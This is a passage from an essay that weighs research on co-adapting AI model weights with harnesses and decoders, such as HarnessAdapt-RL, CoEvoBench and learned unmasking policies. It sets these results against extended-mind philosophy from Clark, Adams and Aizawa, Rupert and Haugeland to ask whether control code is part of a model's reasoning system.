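Le and colleagues sorted each of the model's steps into types such as searching, editing and testing, and measured how much the mix changed. Switching harnesses changed it at least 59 times as much as reinforcement learning did. The model's behaviour during a run therefore depended strongly on the harness, even though training had hardly changed how the model used any one harness.

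They also tested a second model, Seed-Coder-8B, without training it. Seed-Coder scored 4.4 points lower in SWE-agent than in the minimal loop, while Qwen3-8B scored only 0.1 points lower. This is another interaction between weights and harnesses, and it appeared before they had trained either model in them. All 1,000 of Seed-Coder's runs in OpenHands and all 1,000 in Qwen Code ended in an error and produced nothing to grade. A swap can therefore fail completely because two pieces of software don't work together, and such a failure gives very little evidence about whether the weights had adapted to anything.

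The small training gains may be particular to this setup. Le and colleagues trained their model on a fixed set of attempts, not on new ones it generated as it improved, and it solved at most about a tenth of the tasks. Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model solved more than half and gained several points from reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues also trained every copy on data from all four harnesses. To measure how strongly weights adapt to one harness, they would have needed to train a separate copy in each harness and test every copy in all of them, as Mu and colleagues did with much simpler web tasks.

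## Does the control code adapt to the weights in turn?

In most of the experiments so far, only the weights adapted. Kuaishou and Xiaomi varied the harness during training to make their models less dependent on any one harness, not to fit a harness to particular weights. Premise 2 requires a person or an automated procedure to change the control code in response to how the weights behave. The changed code should suit those weights better than it suits others, because a well-made tool can help any model.

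### A harness that changes during training

HarnessAdapt-RL, the method in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, adapts the control code (the harness) as reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. It trains Qwen3.5-9B to fix software bugs. The starting harness, mini-swe-agent, lets the model act only through shell commands. Training makes two passes through 1,058 tasks. Each pass begins with up to five rounds in which the harness can change, each followed by an update to the weights. After these rounds, the harness stays fixed for the rest of the pass.

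In each round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reads the model's latest attempts and may write new tools or hooks. A hook is a small program that adds a message to the context after a specific event, such as a failed test. The old and new harnesses then each run 184 rollouts on the same tasks with the same weights. The procedure compares the two harnesses on pass rate, the share of rollouts that fix the bug, and trainable rate, the share that GRPO can use for learning. It accepts the new harness only if at least one rate rises and neither falls.

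The trainable rate matters because a harness that made every attempt succeed would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. In the first pass, for example, Sol wrote a hook that prompted the model to compare its patch with the task's requirements. The pass rate rose by 2.7% of its previous value, but the trainable rate fell by 7.0%, so the procedure rejected the hook. It accepted six of the nine proposals in total.

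One accepted change to the harness was a response to behavior the model had learned in training. The model tested its fixes less often as training went on, so Sol made the tool that prepares a patch run related tests automatically. In a comparison run that kept the first-pass harness, tests per attempt fell by 57% between the start of the first pass and the start of the second, even though that harness included a testing tool and reminders.

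The table gives each version's average score on three sets of bug-fixing tasks, in the harness named in the first column. For some versions, another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrote hints during training that explained how a repair works without giving the answer. No version had hints during testing.

| Harness | Hints in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with untrained weights | No | 31.1% |
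| Original | No | 35.3% |
| OpenHands | No | 39.0% |
| Original | Yes | 38.3% |
| Evolved before training | Yes | 41.7% |
| Evolved in the first pass only | Yes | 41.9% |
| Evolved in both passes (HarnessAdapt-RL) | Yes | 44.9% |

HarnessAdapt-RL beats plain GRPO by 9.6 points, but the hints alone add 3.0 points. The most useful comparison for premise 2 is with the harness evolved before training. It used the same search steps and tasks, but the weights stayed fixed during the search, and it scored 3.2 points lower than HarnessAdapt-RL. This suggests that revising the harness while the weights are learning helps.

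The evidence for this is somewhat fragile, because the researchers trained each version only once. The acceptance rule also doesn't test whether a gain could be due to chance. The smallest accepted gain was a 3.5% relative rise in the pass rate, or at most six extra successes in 184 rollouts.

### Two sets of weights in two harnesses

The paper also compares two sets of weights across two harnesses. The researchers trained weights A with hints in the original harness and weights B with hints while the harness evolved. They then tested each set in both the original harness and the final evolved one.

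| Test | A, original | A, evolved | B, original | B, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 28.0 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 37.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 34.6 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 39.7 |

Weights B scored up to 7.7 points lower without the evolved tools and hooks, but this drop overstates their dependence, because weights A also gained between 2.0 and 5.3 points from the same tools and hooks without having trained with them. On average, weights A got more than half the benefit that weights B did. The extra benefit to weights B, called the interaction, was 2.5 points over all 1,442 tasks (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.2).

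The fit between weights B and the evolved harness is small. It also doesn't match the pattern biologists look for in local adaptation, because weights A did better in the evolved harness than in their own, original harness. Weights B did about as well as weights A in the original harness, so training with the evolved tools didn't noticeably harm the model's ability to work without them.

Another run tested whether the history of mutual adjustment mattered. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B, with hints, in the final harness from the start. This copy scored 56.8%, 38.3% and 38.9% on the three tests, within one point of HarnessAdapt-RL on each, even though the harness had never changed in response to its weights. Mutual adjustment seems to have been useful for discovering a good harness, but a fresh model trained in that harness then worked about equally well.

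However, the harness had already changed to suit another copy of the same starting model, so the result doesn't show that the harness would work equally well with an unrelated model.

### When the model edits its own harness

In HarnessAdapt-RL, GPT-5.6 Sol writes the tools, and a training algorithm changes the weights. The trained model rewrites neither. This still counts as co-adaptation, but it is a weaker reason to call the tools and weights one system than if the model revised its own harness.

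Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, came closer to the second case. They used Gemma 4 12B, Google's small open model, as a customer-service agent for a shop and an airline. The agent reads the company's policy from separate documents. After a batch of conversations, an untrained copy of Gemma diagnoses the failures and adds rules to the documents. GRPO then trains the agent's weights with the new rules in place. The untrained copy always does the editing, and it changes text that the harness loads, not the harness's program.

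After two rounds, the researchers tested the original and trained weights with and without the added rules. The table gives the percentage of conversations handled correctly.

| Domain and weights | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, original weights | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| Shop, trained weights | 78.3 | 85.1 |
| Airline, original weights | 56.0 | 68.5 |
| Airline, trained weights | 62.5 | 75.5 |

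The rules helped the original weights nearly as much as the trained ones. The interaction, meaning the trained weights' extra gain from the rules, was 2.0 points for the shop and 0.5 for the airline. It may be larger on a stricter measure, the chance of getting the same task right four times in a row. On that measure it was 12.3 points for the shop, though the 95% interval ran from slightly below zero to 25.4.

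Much of the airline improvement came from repairing a fault in how the researchers had split the policy into documents. The rules on free baggage were in a document about booking, which the agent often didn't open when it changed a reservation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 mostly failed the same tasks when they skipped that document. Adding the missing information therefore improved the harness for several models rather than adapting it specifically to Gemma.

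The rules and the trained weights did help in different ways. On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, the rules alone raised success to 27% and the trained weights alone to 5%. On tasks that the original agent had always solved, the trained weights alone succeeded 99% of the time and the rules alone 93%. Two parts of a system can complement each other like this without either being specially adapted to the other.

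Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Harness*, also alternated between changing a harness and training a model, using competition mathematics with a Python tool. A critic model sorts failures by cause and proposes harness changes for those it doesn't attribute to the model being trained. A change is kept only if it fixes some of the failures it targets without making the agent worse at other tasks. The model then learns by imitating successful attempts in the improved harness, not by reinforcement learning. Over two rounds, the average score for two Qwen3 models rose from 58.5% to 78.9%.

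These scores can't show how well the weights and harness fit each other, because both changed in every round and the paper doesn't test the weights from one round with the harness from another. Some of the harness changes would have helped any weights. In one run lasting more than 200 hours, the first configuration crashed after 32 seconds, and the earliest changes fixed the crash and a stuck process. Later, the procedure reverted some specialised prompts because they conflicted with the way Qwen3 already reasoned, which looks more like adapting the harness to particular weights.

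Chen and colleagues worry about "harness debt", in which a model comes to rely on a harness that made up for its weaknesses. They argue that the rising scores show their method reduces this debt. But scores would also rise if the model had become more dependent on a harness still in place. They would have to test the trained weights in the old harness to distinguish between these explanations.

*HarnessX* (2026) links the two kinds of change more tightly by using the same stored attempts to revise the harness and to update the weights with GRPO. It argues for changing both because harness revision eventually reaches a limit, since better tools can't supply reasoning ability that the model lacks.

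### Pairs that fall out of step

The largest interaction in any of these studies comes from *CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can improve a smaller agent by revising its harness and training its weights. The agent starts from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. For 35 of the resulting agents, *CoEvoBench* compares the trained weights with Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, the standard instruction-following version, in each agent's own harness and in a common reference harness.

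| Weights | Harness from the same run | Reference harness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the run | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| Instruct | 30.2% | 37.8% |

The trained weights lose 17.2 points when moved from their own run's harness to the reference harness, while the Instruct weights gain 7.6 from the same change. This difference of almost 25 points shows that the trained weights depend heavily on the harness from their own run.

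The table doesn't show a well-matched pair, though. The Instruct weights score higher in both harnesses, including the one in which the other weights were trained. The Instruct weights also do better in the reference harness, so the revised harnesses don't seem to be good in general. A likely explanation is that a base model that learns to act as an agent from one harness's transcripts learns little beyond that harness's conventions. This would support premise 1 strongly and premise 2 much more weakly.

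*CoEvoBench* also shows that when an AI researcher trained the weights and then revised the harness, the trained weights could score below the untrained base model. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with naive alternation. Training the weights again after the revision raised the score to more than double the base model's.

*CoTrace* (2026) trained agents for command-line tasks and found that the gains largely disappeared in an unfamiliar harness. On a benchmark called Tmax, imitation learning had added 10 solved tasks and reinforcement learning had added 12. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in the baseline harness, the untrained model solved an average of 18.7 tasks, the imitation-trained model solved 18.3, and the reinforcement-trained model solved about one more than the untrained model. Because the tasks changed along with the harness, these figures can't show how much of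 the loss each change caused.

### Harnesses built for a model family

Harnesses probably adapt to weights most often through ordinary engineering, when a company watches its own models fail and changes its product. METR found no clear benefit from this for Claude Code or Codex. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for three Chinese developers, testing each company's model in its own harness and in generic ones. These were Mini-SWE for DeepSWE's programming tasks and Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks.

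| Model | DeepSWE, generic | DeepSWE, own | Terminal-Bench, generic | Terminal-Bench, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5 | 55.8 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4 | 60.2 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 89.9 |

All three models did worse in their developer's harness than in a generic one on DeepSWE, but better on Terminal-Bench. The type of task, or the quality of the particular generic harness, seems to matter more than a close fit between model and harness. If fit were the main influence, the developer's harness should have produced better results on both benchmarks.

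Xia and colleagues also evolved harnesses around frozen weights and found that a harness can adapt to the tasks used in the search. An earlier method, Meta-Harness, raised the score of DeepSeek's model on those tasks but lowered it from 73.2 to 69.0 on DeepSWE. The weights were the same, so the drop came from overfitting to the search tasks. A harness that improves during a search has therefore not necessarily adapted to the weights.

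A harness made for one model can also suit another. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that a stronger model adapted easily to a harness evolved for a weaker one, and often used it better than the weaker model did. But the weaker model no longer fitted the harness well after it was trained to imitate the stronger model's complete attempts, so this training disrupted the fit more than switching to the stronger model did.

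### Decoders that learn

Decoders can adapt too. In the simplest case, a developer tries several temperatures on a finished model and keeps the best. Diffusion language models leave much more room for adaptation because their decoders make more choices. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and predicts a token for every blank at once. The decoder selects which predictions to keep, and the network uses them to predict the remaining tokens again. Filling many blanks at once is fast, but the tokens may not fit together.

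Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, trained a decoder to choose which positions to fill. The decoder is a network less than 0.01% of the size of the language model. Its main input is the language model's confidence in its prediction at each position, and it outputs a probability of filling each one. They trained it using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers reached in few steps, and kept the language model's weights frozen.

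Here the decoder is the policy and the language model is part of the environment, the reverse of ordinary training. The learned decoder matched the best hand-written rules when the model filled its answer in short blocks, and beat them when the model could fill any part of the answer at any time. The control code clearly adapted to the weights, but the weights did not adapt in return.

*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) lets the decoder blank out tokens again so that the model can revise them. With a budget of eight calls to the language model, this decoder solved 50.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 38.3% for a version that couldn't blank out tokens. The decoder also uses the language model's internal state at each position, and without that information the score fell to 45.1%. Internal states differ between models, so this decoder is tied more closely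 to one network than that of Jazbec and colleagues, which uses confidences that any masked diffusion model can supply.

Shibaev and colleagues trained separate decoders for budgets of 4 to 64 calls. The decoder trained for a given budget generally did best at that budget, though others could come close. They also describe an earlier method, DCoLT, that uses GRPO to train a diffusion model and its decoder together. This is full mutual adaptation, with no outside model editing either part.

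For ordinary language models, *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) presents AutoDeco, which adds small output layers that predict a temperature and a top-p threshold for each token. The software still divides the scores by the temperature, removes unlikely tokens and samples from the rest. But the learned weights now determine both settings, so part of the decoder's job has moved into the network.

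### Moving temperature into the weights

For temperature, the same move is possible without any training. In the last step of a forward pass, the network multiplies an internal vector $h$ by an output matrix $W$ to get the scores. The decoder then divides the scores by the temperature. Dividing the matrix by the temperature beforehand gives the same result:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Wh}{T}\right) = \text{softmax}\left(\left(\frac{W}{T}\right)h\right)$$

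With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "Need", "User" and "We", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Doubling every number in the output matrix while leaving the temperature at 1 would change the scores to 4, 2 and 0 and give the same probabilities. Apart from rounding differences, nobody could tell the two changes apart by prompting the system.

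Truncation can't move into the matrix in this way, because softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability unless its score is minus infinity.

A very low score can almost rule a token out. If "Need" and "User" keep their scores of 2 and 1, a score of about −11.5 for "We" makes its probability one in a million. But if unwanted tokens had a combined chance of one in a million at each step, an answer of 10,000 tokens would still have a 1% chance of containing one. Top-p truncation also removes different tokens in different contexts, so no fixed change to the matrix could reproduce its effect. The rest of the network would have to learn when to rule out each token.

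An engineer could instead build the truncation rule into the network's last layer. But that would be the same rule in a different file.

Larger pieces of work can also move between the harness and the weights, depending on the training. In HarnessAdapt-RL, hints that explained how a repair works raised the model's later score, measured without hints, from 35.3% to 38.3%. Hints that named the file and the exact change helped more during training but lowered the later score to 32.7%, because the model had skipped the search for the bug, which it later had to do alone. The airline's baggage rules stayed in the harness for a similar reason. They were always in the context during training, so the reward never required Gemma to memorise them.

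### Replacing training with a sampler

Work can also move from the weights to the decoder. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) took models without reinforcement learning for reasoning and changed only how they sampled from them. Their method, power sampling, makes likely texts more likely by raising the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1:

$$P_\alpha(\text{text}) \propto P(\text{text})^\alpha$$

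Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model starts with "Need" 60% of the time and "User" 40%. "Need" can lead to ten equally likely answers, each with a probability of 0.06, while "User" leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of starting with "Need" to 69%, because it uses only the first token's probabilities at that step. Power sampling with $\alpha = 2$ squares the probabilities of the complete answers. The "User" answer gets $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the ten "Need" answers together get $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$, so after normalizing, the chance of starting with "User" is 82%.

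No computer can list every possible text, so the sampler repeatedly revises a draft. Each time, it picks a point in the draft, has the network rewrite everything after that point, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. The many rewrites make it much slower than ordinary sampling. On mathematics, coding and science questions, it achieved much of the improvement that reinforcement learning brings, without changing any weights.

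A more elaborate decoder can do some of what training would otherwise do. But it relies on the network for every candidate text and probability, so it can't supply abilities the network lacks.

### Is the boundary arbitrary, or are the parts replaceable?

Temperature gives the strongest reason to think the line between weights and control code is arbitrary, because scaling the output matrix is mathematically equivalent to scaling in the decoder. If a factor of two can be in either place without affecting any answer, it seems odd to count it as part of the reasoning system in one and not the other. This is a good objection to including the weights but excluding the decoder merely because it is ordinary code. The objection is weaker for power sampling, which produces similar results through a different computation. It hardly applies to a weather lookup, since no change to the weights could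 give the network today's temperature in San Francisco.

The other reading is that the parts are replaceable. A different sampler can replace some training, and new weights can learn to use an existing harness. This weakens any argument based on a special bond between particular weights and particular code, but it doesn't prove that the control code is outside the system, because a car's battery is replaceable and is still part of the car.

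The first reading better supports including the decoder, but it doesn't support the argument from mutual adaptation, because the temperature identity holds for any weights and any positive temperature. It holds even for random weights that have never been trained with a decoder.

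## Does mutual adaptation make two things one system?

According to premise 4, parts belong to one system if they have adapted to each other and performance falls when someone replaces either one. Researchers have mostly measured only a small fit between weights and control code, but premise 4 is about what such a fit would show, so an ideal case tests it best. Suppose a set of weights and a harness have each changed many times to suit the other, and both perform badly when paired with anything else. Would that make the harness part of the reasoning system? Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a notebook or a pencil can be part of someone's thinking, and most of their criteria also apply to the weights and harness.

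### What the reward selects

One defence of premise 4 appeals to how reinforcement learning works. A checking program scores a finished answer that neither the weights nor the code could have produced alone, so the reward is for what they produce together. One might say that training therefore selects the pair, much as natural selection favours whole animals rather than individual hearts.

The reward depends on the weights and harness together, but the usual methods don't select them as a pair. GRPO normally compares rollouts from the same harness and changes only the weights. HarnessAdapt-RL also compares two harnesses, but with the same weights in both. Neither step compares pairs that differ in both parts, and this can change the result. In the invented crossed comparison from the first section, weights A scored 80 with code A and 50 with code B, while weights B scored 55 with code A.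 Suppose weights B score 90 with code B. Comparing the two matched pairs directly would select weights B with code B. But a procedure that starts with weights A and code A, replaces one part at a time and keeps only improvements would never reach that pair, because the first replacement would lower the score from 80 to 50 or 55.

Shared reward is also too broad a test for what belongs to a reasoning system. When Jin and colleagues trained a model to use a search engine, they rewarded what the weights, the code, the search engine and its copy of Wikipedia produced together. Everything a successful rollout relied on contributed to that success, so shared reward can't distinguish the parts of a reasoning system from the things it depends on.

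Chalmers's account of implementation left open whether the reasoning is the step from a text to a set of scores or the whole path from a question to an answer. A more careful defender could use selection to settle this. Training rewarded right answers, so it selected for the whole path, which includes the decoder.

This is probably the best use of the selection argument, but before reinforcement learning, developers train the same weights to predict the next token of existing text. That stage needs no decoder, because the training software calculates the error directly from the network's scores. It selects for the step from text to scores, so the two stages support different boundaries for the reasoning system. If the later stage mattered more, as the defender might say, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating text, would have a smaller reasoning system than QwQ-32B, which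 learned by reinforcement, even when both run in the same loop.

### Incorporating a tool or using one

Clark (2008), in *Supersizing the Mind*, distinguishes incorporating a tool from merely using it. He describes experiments in which macaques learned to reach for food with a rake. Some macaque neurons respond both to touch on the hand and to objects seen near it. After five minutes with the rake, some of these neurons also responded to objects anywhere along the rake's length, as if it were part of the arm.

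A creature could match an expert's skill without this change if it represented the rake's length and calculated quickly enough what was now within reach. Clark would call that "use", whereas in "incorporation" the brain recalibrates so that it automatically treats anything the rake can reach as near.

Clark suggests that the equivalent in thinking is a problem-solving routine with "deep implicit commitments" to outside information or operations being available. He admits that knowing what to look for is much harder here than with the rake.

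On this reading, reinforcement learning can produce something like incorporation. The lever game from the section on harnesses seems to be an example. The model had learned to choose the lowest position missing from the harness's list, and it kept following this policy when the list was gone. Mu and colleagues' model relied heavily on the order of the fields in each observation and mostly failed when that order was reversed. A model that reads the description of an unfamiliar tool and works out how to call it is closer to merely using it.

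But Clark's distinction doesn't require adaptation on both sides. The macaque's brain changed while the rake stayed the same, so if incorporation makes something a part, premise 2 is unnecessary.

A routine can also have deep commitments to things that are clearly not part of it. Walking depends on the usual strength of gravity, as astronauts notice when they return to Earth, but gravity isn't part of anyone's nervous system. Clark could answer that he means only commitments to information and to operations on it. That would exclude gravity because of the kind of contribution it makes, regardless of how closely the walker has adapted to it.

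Xiaomi trained its language models in several harnesses so that they would depend less on any one. If a harness is part of the system to the extent that the model depends on that particular harness, this training makes the harness less a part of the system, which is odd because the harness does the same work in every run.

### Degrees of integration

Menary (2007), in *Cognitive Integration*, argues that internal and external processes complement each other in completing a task, and that manipulating symbols outside the head can itself be a cognitive process. He adds that we can't understand this manipulation without the norms that govern it, such as the rules for carrying a digit in long addition.

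Menary's account suits a reasoning model quite well, because the model has learned norms of roughly this kind when it learned to write tool calls in a set format and use the results in its next step. However, two things can complement each other without having adapted to each other. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, the new rules and the trained weights helped with different tasks, yet the rules helped nearly as much with the original weights as with the trained ones.

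Heersmink (2015), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, treats integration as a matter of degree along eight dimensions: information flow, reliability, durability, trust, procedural transparency, informational transparency, individualization and transformation. Mutual adaptation corresponds roughly to the last two, how far a tool has been fitted to its user and how far using it has changed the user. A perfectly adapted pair could therefore score low on the other six. For example, an agent might need a specially built tool only once a year.

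Heersmink offers the dimensions as tools for investigation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. A higher score means more integration, but no particular score marks the point at which two things become one system. Premise 4 needs such a point, unless its defender accepts that control code is part of the system only to a degree.

*Mind and artifact* (2012), an earlier paper by the same author, distinguishes one-way influence, two-way influence and continuous reciprocal causation, in which each side constantly affects the other. During a run, the network and decoder take turns influencing each other, one token at a time. Mutual adaptation is also two-way, but it happens between rounds of training, over hours or weeks. Premise 4 relies on this slow exchange, but most theories of integration are about what happens while someone is thinking. A network with random weights could exchange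 tokens with a decoder just as fast as a trained one.

### The coupling-constitution objection

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2010) opens with a joke in which someone asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and the answer is that it was coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that an object is part of someone's thinking from its close interaction with the thinker. Their counterexample is the nerve cells that make muscles contract. These cells are coupled to the muscles but aren't part of them, and the nerve's release of a chemical signal isn't part of the contraction.

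Mutual adaptation is not enough to make one thing part of another. Nerves and muscles adapt to each other as they develop, and a muscle that loses its nerve wastes away, yet the nerve is not part of the muscle.

Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reply that defenders of the extended mind claim that two coupled things make up a third thing, not that one becomes part of the other. The nerve isn't part of the muscle, but both are parts of the system that moves the arm. Similarly, the argument about control code only has to show that the decoder and the weights are both parts of something larger, not that the decoder is part of the weights. This seems a good answer to the objection as Adams and Aizawa state it.

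Even if mutual adaptation makes two things one system, it leaves open what kind of system they form. Adams and Maher imagine a bungee jumper called Nat. His movements and the cord's depend on each other so closely that nobody could explain one without the other, but none of his thinking takes place in the cord. If the makers adjusted the cord to Nat's weight after every jump, and Nat practised until he jumped well with this cord and badly with any other, the two would have adapted to each other. They would be one mechanical system, but the cord still wouldn't think. Premise 4 could therefore be true and the argument could still fail, because two things can form one system without forming one *reasoning* system.

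Adams and Aizawa think the missing step is a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve nonderived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on social convention. The word "dog" means dogs because English speakers use it that way, but Adams and Aizawa hold that a thought about a dog gets its meaning differently. They concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive.

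Adams and Aizawa's test is hard to apply to a language model. The meanings of the words in its text come from human convention, and people disagree about whether the network's internal activity has any meaning of its own. If it has none, both the network and the control code fail the test, and by that standard there is no reasoning system for either to belong to.

In a reply printed after Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark points out that a single brain cell doesn't think, so it is a mistake to ask whether a pencil is cognitive by itself. Coupling matters because it can make an object part of a larger system that thinks. This point weakens Sloan's argument that the generation loop is just an ordinary computer program, since each multiplication in a forward pass is ordinary arithmetic too.

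Clark agrees that not every kind of coupling is enough. For a notebook to count as part of someone's memory, he and Chalmers required that the owner reliably has it and usually consults it, trusts its contents more or less automatically, and can easily access the information. Adams and Maher list a further condition, that the owner endorsed each entry before writing it down. That condition concerns the past, but only where the information came from. None of the conditions requires the notebook and its owner to have adapted to each other.

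### A persisting set of mechanisms

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that thinking can depend heavily on outside objects, but thinks we can usually explain this dependence without counting the objects as part of the thinking. He calls this view embedded cognition, and calls the view that the objects are part of the thinking extended cognition. When both explain the facts equally well, he prefers the embedded view because it requires a smaller change to existing theory.

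Rupert also denies that something must be part of a thing because it is needed to explain it. A historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Similarly, explaining why the model in the lever game always picks position 1 requires describing the harness it trained in, but that harness isn't present when the model makes the mistake.

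Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, refines and defends a criterion he first proposed ten years earlier. He regards flexibility as central to intelligence, so he defines a cognitive system as a set of mechanisms that contribute in many overlapping combinations to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. For each kind of behaviour and each group of mechanisms, one calculates the probability that some members contribute, given that the rest do. The mechanisms that appear often among the high probabilities make up the system. The number of probabilities grows quickly, and four mechanisms already produce 50 for a single kind of behaviour.

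A simplified example shows how this differs from premise 4. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of task and has two tools. One is a file viewer that nobody has tuned to the model, and the agent uses it in nearly every run of nine kinds of task. The other is a patching tool that is useful for only one kind of task. Engineers have revised it to suit the model, and the model has learned to depend on it. If we count only pairs of the network and one tool, each kind of task can supply two high probabilities, one that the tool contributes given that the network does, and one that the network contributes given that the tool does.

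| Tool | Adapted to the model | Kinds of task | High probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| File viewer | No | 9 | 18 |
| Patching tool | Yes | 1 | 2 |

Rupert's criterion favours the file viewer. Mutual adaptation can make a tool more specialised, and specialised tools do badly on this measure.

The criterion doesn't exclude all control code, though. Rupert separates a lasting architecture from the temporary materials it works on, and for people this usually puts the boundary at the skin. In an AI agent, the weights and much of the control code last from run to run, while questions and tool results change.

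### Fins, water and cooking

One thing can fit another extremely well without being part of the same organism. Fins suit water, for example, but water isn't part of the animal. A defender of premise 4 can fairly reply that engineers adapt harnesses to weights, while water doesn't adapt to fins. This difference explains why the argument needs premise 2 as well as premise 1.

Niche construction is a better test because the surroundings change too. Biologists use the term for the ways organisms alter their environment, as beavers do when they dam a stream. The philosopher Kim Sterelny (2010), in *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?*, applies the idea to thinking. People make tools and organise information to support what they do, and this improves the fit between them and their world. He regards the extended mind as a limiting case of this support. He finds niche construction more helpful for understanding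 human action, though he doesn't call the extended-mind view false.

The reading notes *Theory of Niche Construction* list digestion as one of his examples. Some animals have powerful jaws and spend a lot of time chewing, while humans cook their food and have bred livestock that is better to eat. The adaptation is mutual, since breeding changed the animals while human jaws and teeth became smaller. Someone who switched to raw, wild food would probably do badly. The relationship meets every condition in premise 4, but few people would call a cow or a saucepan part of the human digestive system.

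The best reason for calling cooking digestion outside the body is that heat starts to break food down, as digestion does. That reason would be just as good if the cook had never used the saucepan before.

Niche construction also bears on the selection argument. In a later chapter, Sterelny connects the extended mind with Richard Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype, which says that a gene's effects can include things outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. Natural selection can favour genes because the dams they help to build contribute to the beaver's success. Selection has then shaped both the beaver and the dam, but the dam isn't one of the beaver's organs.

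A pond and a saucepan aren't alive, so a defender might still hope for more from symbiosis, in which two organisms evolve together.

### Seventeen bits

Another approach looks at how parts interact now, regardless of how they came to fit each other. Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Each part behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods the other parts affect it only in aggregate. In a building, for example, air mixes quickly inside each room and heat leaks slowly through the walls, so one room affects the next through its average temperature rather than its individual air currents.

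In *Having Thought*, John Haugeland (1998) turned this idea into a test for where one component ends and another begins. He looks for an interface, a point of contact where interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. Adams and Maher illustrate the test with a university department. Its members discuss a job candidate at length and then send the dean a short report. The discussion takes place inside a component, and the report passes between components.

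A token resembles the report to the dean. With a vocabulary of 150,000, choosing one token conveys at most

$$\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2 \text{ bits}$$

Inside a network, each layer passes thousands of numbers, called activations, to the next. If there are 4,096 of them at 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

A token usually conveys much less information than its maximum. In the earlier example of "Need", "User" and "We", the draw at a temperature of 1 conveys about 1.2 bits on average. With only two candidates, if training has raised the probability of the likelier one to 0.999, the draw conveys about 0.01 bits. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain, so training a model in a loop with a decoder can leave the model and decoder less tightly coupled by this measure.

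The channel is also narrow in only one direction. The decoder receives the whole list of scores, which carries about as much information as the activations the network computes it from. The decoder reduces this list to a single token only when it makes the draw. Haugeland's test therefore puts the boundary at the draw, inside the decoder, rather than between the weights and the control code.

Wherever the boundary falls, it separates components, not whole systems. Haugeland understands a system as a relatively self-contained whole made of components that meet at interfaces, so a department with a narrow link to the dean is still part of the university. He used the wide channels between mind and body to argue that they form "a single closely-knit unity". The 17-bit limit rules out that argument for the network and the rest of the loop, but it doesn't show that they belong to different systems.

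Clark rejects bandwidth even as a test for whether two things are separate components. He argues that computers joined by extremely fast connections are still separate machines because it is easy to unplug one and plug in another. By this standard, weights and control code are clearly separate components, since anyone can load gpt-oss into different software and choose a different sampler. After mutual adaptation, swapping one of them reduces performance more, but in the best-controlled case the extra loss was only 2.5 points, the interaction measured for HarnessAdapt-RL.

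A defender could also reply that a narrow channel can be indispensable. Without the 17 bits, generation would stop after one forward pass. Adams and Maher give the example of multiplying 49,885,320 by 12,534,959 with pencil and paper. Each written digit conveys at most 3.3 bits, but the working depends on which digits are on the page and where they are. A long chain of reasoning tokens is more like this multiplication than like writing "2 + 2 = 4", where the writer knows the answer before picking up the pencil.

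This reply refutes the claim that narrow channels don't matter. But the power supply is indispensable too, and it carries no information about the problem. The written digits differ because changing one changes the next step of the calculation in a specific way. That difference comes from what happens during the calculation, whether or not the person and the notation have adapted to each other.

### The same system without the history

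A thought experiment can separate the effect of history from the effect of present interactions. Suppose two physically identical computers hold exactly the same weights, decoder and harness. On the first, engineers spent a year training the weights and revising the code to suit each other. On the second, a fault filled an empty disk with random data that happened to form the same files. This is possible in principle but extremely unlikely, since eight billion weights of 16 bits each would require 128 billion bits to come out right. Both computers would give every answer with the same probability, and both would lose the same number of points after any swap.

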